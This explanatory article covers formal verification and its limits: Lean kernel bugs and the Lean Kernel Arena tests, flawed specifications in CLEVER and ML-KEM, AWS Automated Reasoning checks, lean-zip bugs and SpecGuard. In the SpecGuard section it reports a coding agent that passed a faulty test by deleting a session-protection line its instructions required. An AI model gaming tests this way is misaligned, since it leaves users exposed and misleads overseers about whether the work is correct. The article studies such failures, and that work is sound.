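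Using Lean to verify a kernel for Lean is somewhat circular. If the official kernel has a bug, it might accept an invalid proof that lean4lean is correct. An honest mistake in Carneiro's proofs is unlikely to happen to exploit such a bug. The circularity is more of a concern if a language model writes the correctness proof and makes many attempts, so it is more important in that case to check the result with an unrelated kernel.

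The formally verified kernels con-leche and con-ron did not accept any of the Arena's invalid proofs or reject any valid ones. But each gave no verdict on three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, which the Arena allows when a test uses features the checker does not support. A user whose proof needs one of those features has to rely on another kernel.

Proving that a kernel follows the rules of Lean's logic does not prove that the rules are consistent. Mathematicians argue that they are by interpreting Lean's statements as statements about sets. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026), the abstract of a conference talk, reports that nobody had turned this argument into a machine-checked proof by January 2026. Such a proof would need stronger assumptions than Lean's own, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.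 De Moura attributes the Collatz bug to the implementation rather than the logic, and the other bugs described here are also mistakes in programs.

### Can developers fix a checker for good?

Developers can usually fix a kernel bug completely because they can identify the missing check and add it for every input. After the Collatz fix, Lean's kernel checks all parameters of this kind. Blocking one text that fools a model-based verifier doesn't guarantee that other texts won't fool it.

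A fix also applies to the past, because rechecking old proofs with the corrected kernel takes computing time but no new mathematical work.

Developers can turn a bug into a permanent test so that it does not return when somebody later rewrites the code. Lean Kernel Arena did this with the Collatz bug in *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts the invalid proof, while the current version, nanoda and lean4lean reject it. Such tests also help developers of other kernels. A Python kernel called rpylean wrongly accepts the proof in the results published with Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which covers the bug with stored comparisons, but rejects it in the November results.

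A fix can miss other copies of the same mistake. Another part of the official kernel had its own copy of the faulty test for propositions, which had to be corrected separately. Versions of the bug can also survive in other kernels. The checker still-nanoda accepts an invalid proof in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* that relies on the same missing check, although the current nanoda does not.

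The tests cover only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. In February, Breitner reported that the three complete kernels could pass all of the Arena's tests, though not all at the same time. The official kernel already had the Collatz bug, but there was no test for it.

Lean's developers have therefore also added checks that may catch errors caused by bugs nobody has discovered yet. The kernel generates rules for reasoning about the values of each new type, and it used to accept these rules without checking them because it had generated them itself. The bug with stored comparisons produced a faulty rule, and Lean Kernel Arena notes that the affected versions generated the same faulty rule again when they rechecked the exported proof. Since September, the kernel has checked the generated rules before using them, including whether each one gives a result of the right type.

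## Who checks that the right property was proved?

A sound checker accepts every proof that an output meets the specification, even if the specification is wrong. Better kernels cannot prevent this, because a kernel receives only the formal specification, not the intention behind it. Somebody has to compare the specification with the intention, because no proof can replace that comparison.

### Four attempts to specify sorting

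Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that it "returns a sorted list", which formally means that no number in the result is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

The developer can rule this out by requiring the result to be as long as the input, but a function that returns the right number of zeros still passes. The developer can then require the result to contain the same values as the input. Given [3, 1, 3], a function could still return [1, 1, 3], which has the right length and values but replaces a 3 with a 1. Finally, the developer can require each value to occur exactly as often in the result as in the input.

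The table shows which results each version accepts for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Requirements | [] | [0, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 3] | [1, 3, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Also the same length | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Also the same values | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Also the same number of each value | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

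For a list of numbers, the final version allows only one result per input. But if the function sorts customer orders by date, the specification leaves open which of two orders from the same day comes first. It also sets no limit on how long the function may take.

A repair can also make the specification too strict. If the developer requires each number to be smaller than the next, no function can meet it for the input [2, 2].

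Another way to specify a function is to write a simple, slow version of it. For sorting, the simple version could repeatedly take out the smallest remaining number. In a March 2026 talk, De Moura gave the example of a three-line specification of a function that changes every item in a tree. A model then wrote a faster version and proved that it always gives the same result, in 70 lines altogether. Programmers can read such a specification without learning much logic, but if the simple version has a bug, the proof guarantees that the fast one has it too.

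### When a model writes the specification

Most people cannot write formal specifications, so they may ask a language model to translate their request into one. The translation can vary between runs. For example, if a shop's rule is that orders over $100 ship free, one translation might apply the limit before discounts and another after them. A deterministic checker could then accept a program under the first translation and reject the same program under the second.

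A wrong translation can also go unnoticed because it leads to the expected verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation that has "less than" where it should have "greater than". The solver can find values that satisfy the wrong formula and values that satisfy the right one, so it returns the same verdict for both.

If a correct reference formula is available, a solver can compare the translation with it by searching for a case that satisfies one formula but not the other. If no such case exists, the two formulas are equivalent. In normal use there is no reference, because a user who already had the right formula would not need a translation.

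Singh and colleagues therefore compared ways to detect wrong translations without one. Their main test set had 950 translations by language models, including 260 that were wrong but led to the expected verdict. They measured how reliably each method gave correct translations higher scores than wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing five translations of the same problem scored 0.863, and a model trained for the task scored 0.961. On a smaller set, translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original problem scored 0.578. The trained model is still a model-based verifier and makes mistakes.

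*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a deterministic check instead. A fixed linguistic analysis works out the possible logical readings of an English sentence, and the system certifies a model's translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. If the sentence is ambiguous, the certified reading may not be the one the writer meant.

### Amazon's two steps

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* divides each check into translation, in which language models may make errors, and validation, which is mathematically sound. The whole process works as follows:

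1. Language models translate the policy document into variables and logical rules. This happens once, and the company's staff can review and test the rules.
2. For each answer, several language models separately translate the customer's question and the chatbot's reply into the same variables.
3. If enough of these translations agree, a solver checks whether the reply follows from the rules. Otherwise the system reports that the text is ambiguous.

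*Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that offers a conventional mortgage to a customer with $30,000 to put down on a $350,000 house. The policy requires a down payment of at least 20% for such a mortgage. The solver calculates that the customer's down payment is 8.57% of the price, and the system marks the answer as invalid.

An, Bayless and colleagues measured the error rates of Amazon's system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Using policy rules that nobody had reviewed, they tested the system three times on each of 563 answers, which gave 558 decisions about wrong answers and 1,131 about correct ones.

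| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that must agree, then a solver | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 94.4% |
| One translation, then a solver | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 92.2% |
| Three language model judges that must agree, no solver | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 92.4% |

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% for the first method, but they use the word to mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A system that never approved anything would score 100%. In the usual sense of the word, the solver is sound but the system as a whole is not. Buliani and colleagues write that over 99% of the system's approvals were correct, but the figure in the table is 94.4%.

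The solver applies the rules exactly, so the ten wrong approvals must come from faulty translations or from mistakes in the test labels. Requiring three translations to agree removed most of the errors that a single translation let through, but it cannot catch a misreading that all three share.

Reviewing the rules helped in a small test on an airline's refund policy. Before the review, the system approved 11 of 44 correct answers and two wrong ones. After several hours of human work on the rules, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. The reviewers also found that the policy itself was unclear. It offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but did not specify whether passengers who travelled anyway would qualify, a question only the airline can settle.

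An approval also covers only the parts of an answer that the models translated. AWS warns that the system might approve a late homework submission with a fake doctor's note if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The system should list the fake note as untranslated, so the company's software has to check that list as well as the verdict.

### Reviewing and testing a specification

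De Moura expects people to remain responsible for reading the formal statement and confirming that it is what they meant. This works only if the statement stays the same after the review, so comparator takes it from a separate, trusted file. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) follows the same principle for proofs about a compression library. Each agent may edit a single proof file, but not the definitions or the statements it has to prove. If an agent finds that a statement is unprovable, it has to explain why and suggest one correction, and a person decides whether to make it.

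People can also test a specification on results they already know to be right or wrong, as in the sorting table. A specification that accepts a wrong result is too weak, and one that rejects a right result is too strong. Such tests are easy to read, but they catch only the errors somebody thought to test for.

### Why valid specifications failed an equivalence test

A third defence is to have two people or models independently translate the same request into specifications, and then prove that the two are equivalent. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026; first published in May 2026 as *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*) examines CLEVER, a benchmark that scores models in this way. CLEVER has 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. The model writes its own specification without seeing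 the reference, and then tries to prove that it is equivalent to the reference.

Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 problems (98.8%), but passed the equivalence test on only 67 (41.6%). Claude itself judged whether its specifications were valid, and the researchers inspected its reasoning.

The gap exists mainly because 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER reviewed these findings and accepted all of them. One more problem had a faulty helper definition, which left 80 problems with a sound reference. Of these, Claude passed the test on 65, interpreted the description in a different but reasonable way on 13, and failed to write a valid specification on two.

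Of the flawed references, 21 were based on a wrong interpretation of the English description, and another 48 expressed the specification incorrectly in Lean. The most common Lean mistake, which affected 15 problems, was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, the specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list could be that if the list is not empty, the function returns its largest number. With "and", the specification also requires the list not to be empty, so no function can meet it for an empty list.

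Specifications that no function can meet also expose a flaw in CLEVER's test. The test treats two specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every function f,

f meets P on all inputs ⟺ f meets Q on all inputs.

If no function meets either specification, both sides of the equivalence are always false, so it holds even if P is about sorting and Q is about prime numbers. Two of Claude's 67 passes were of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working function that meets each of them.

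The reasonable differences in interpretation mostly concerned unusual inputs. One specification might require the largest-number function to return 0 for an empty list, while another leaves that case unspecified. Both are defensible but not equivalent. The researchers also asked Claude to write several reasonable interpretations for each of 105 problems. Only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications were equivalent to the reference.

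Proving programs correct did not reliably expose the bad references. Claude wrote programs for 104 problems and proved that they met the reference specifications, but 34 of those specifications were flawed. The proofs were still valid because they only had to show that the programs met the specifications as written. Automated testing had also missed most of the flaws. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it flagged only 18 of the 161 problems.

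### Proving that a task contradicts itself

Programming tasks often come with two specifications, a description in English and a set of tests. If the two conflict, a coding agent may cheat instead of reporting the problem. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) shows an agent that passed a faulty test by deleting a line that gave users a new session identifier, even though its instructions explicitly required it to keep this protection against session hijacking.

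Their system, SpecGuard, looks for such conflicts before the agent starts work:

1. A model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean.
2. The model separately translates the tests into Lean.
3. It writes a connector, which matches the inputs and results in the tests with those in the specification.
4. Lean runs the specification on the test inputs and, if at least one result differs from what the test demands, checks a proof of the conflict.

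The proof establishes that no program f satisfies both formal versions:

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f).

Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 tasks based on real software projects and altered the tests to contradict the descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a majority vote of five verdicts from a language model judge, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both.

| Result | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
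| Reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on the unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage was that it rarely cleared a faulty task, because it usually reported that it could not decide. It also supplied Lean proofs, which other people can check, for most of the conflicts it found. These proofs covered 51.1% of all the altered tasks.

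Each proof depends on the translations. The researchers read 60 of the certified cases, from four models, all with proofs that Lean had accepted. They found 52 faithful to the original task, two weak and six spurious. In a separate review of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% of the errors came from the connector and none from Lean's proof checking.

SpecGuard also found nine of 22 naturally occurring conflicts in public projects, eight of them with a proof. It wrongly cleared one task and could not decide on the other twelve. The method assumes that the English description is right, so it cannot catch mistakes in the description.

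Independent translations agreed much more often in another of their tests, which used 187 programming problems from VERINA. Lean proved that 180 of SpecGuard's specifications (96.3%) were equivalent to the human-written references. The difference from CLEVER suggests that clear descriptions and good references can matter as much as the model's skill.

### The parts of lean-zip that nobody had proved

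A specification can be correct and still leave out a property that users need. In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean. They proved that, at every compression level and for all data under one gigabyte, decompressing compressed data returns the original.

On its own, this theorem has a gap like the ones in the sorting example, because a "compressor" that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. Other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file.

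The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not assume the code was free of bugs, and let Claude test it over a weekend. Claude ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests, which exposed no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

The first bug allows a denial of service, an attack that stops a program from working. A ZIP archive lists the sizes of the files inside it, and lean-zip reserved memory based on a listed size without checking it. A 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The proofs did not cover the code that reads archives. A theorem limiting how much memory this code may request could have ruled out the bug.

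The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra space for its own records. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, so with n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum wrapped round to 23. The program could then read a huge amount of data into a 23-byte space and overwrite whatever was stored next to it.

No theorem about lean-zip's Lean code would have caught the second bug, because such theorems assume that the runtime works correctly. To catch it, someone would have had to verify the runtime or the finished machine code, as Anthropic and Theorem did for the 123 libraries.

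### The dispute over CE Labs' cryptography

CE Labs, called Cryspen on its own website, develops libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. In *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, published on 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, accused the company of promising more than it had proved. The paper quoted marketing that described libcrux as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance", and reported vulnerabilities in CE Labs' libraries.

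CE Labs' chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged several recent bugs but said they were outside the verified code. One was in fallback code for certain processors and another in an unverified wrapper around verified code. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself, that each component's documentation recorded what had been proved, and that libcrux was still a pre-release library. He also acknowledged that HACL*, an older library he had worked on, had contained two specification errors in nine years of use.

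Symbolic Software then examined the verified parts, and its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reports two wrong specifications and one false lemma for ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to withstand quantum computers. One of the specifications describes a step that divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual method is to add half the divisor before dividing, but the specification always added 1,664, the right number for a different step. With d = 1, an input of 0 gave 832 instead of 0. The false lemma stated that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit in a single bit.

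In both cases where the specification was wrong, the program was correct. A checker that compared the program with its specification would have failed to find a proof, and somebody would probably have noticed the error. According to Symbolic Software, this never happened because the project's default settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while its status table listed them as complete. Bhargavan's post predates these findings.

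Symbolic Software (2026) also complains that CE Labs closed four of Symbolic Software's proposed fixes and publicly accused it of bad faith. It says elsewhere that CE Labs later adopted the fixes under the name of CE Labs' chief executive. Bhargavan does not discuss these complaints in the post, but asks reviewers to work constructively with CE Labs and to be patient while it investigates their reports.

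Symbolic Software extended its criticism to CE Labs' verification tools in *The Verification Facade* (2026). The current version of its main paper, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), lists thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. This distribution fits Bhargavan's observation that most bugs occur outside the verified parts. If "verified code" includes specifications and unchecked proofs, however, the other four contradict his statement that the verified parts had none. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library from AWS, but credits AWS with documenting the library's limits more clearly and checking its proofs automatically.

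### Does verification only move the problem?

A sceptic can object that verification only replaces the question of whether a program is right with the question of whether its specification is right, and people can also make mistakes in specifications.

The second question is often much easier. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, while Claude's proof takes about 13 million lines. The final sorting specification has two conditions, that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same number of each value as the input. These conditions apply to every sorting program a model might write, so a reviewer who has approved them does not need to start again when the model produces a different program. If somebody later finds a mistake in the specification, they can correct it once and recheck all the programs.

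*Position* (2026) similarly replies that when a language model's translation goes to a sound checker such as Lean, the final decision still comes from the checker. This is true, but the check guarantees only that the output matches the translation. SpecGuard's six spurious certificates had all passed such a checker.

Short specifications can also be wrong. About half of CLEVER's were, although each describes a single function. The faulty ML-KEM specifications stayed in place for about a year and a half. A short specification helps only if someone reads it carefully or runs the proofs that would expose a mismatch.

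Moving the problem to the specification is easiest to justify when one specification applies to many outputs. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a named authority publish a fixed rule, for example for calculating tax, and that AI systems attach to each answer a proof that it complies. The method does not check whether the rule itself is correct, but one careful review of the rule would benefit everyone who relies on those answers. The justification is weaker when a model writes a new specification for every request, because there may be as many specifications to review as outputs. Amazon's service falls between these cases, because a company can review its policy rules once but each chatbot answer needs a new translation.
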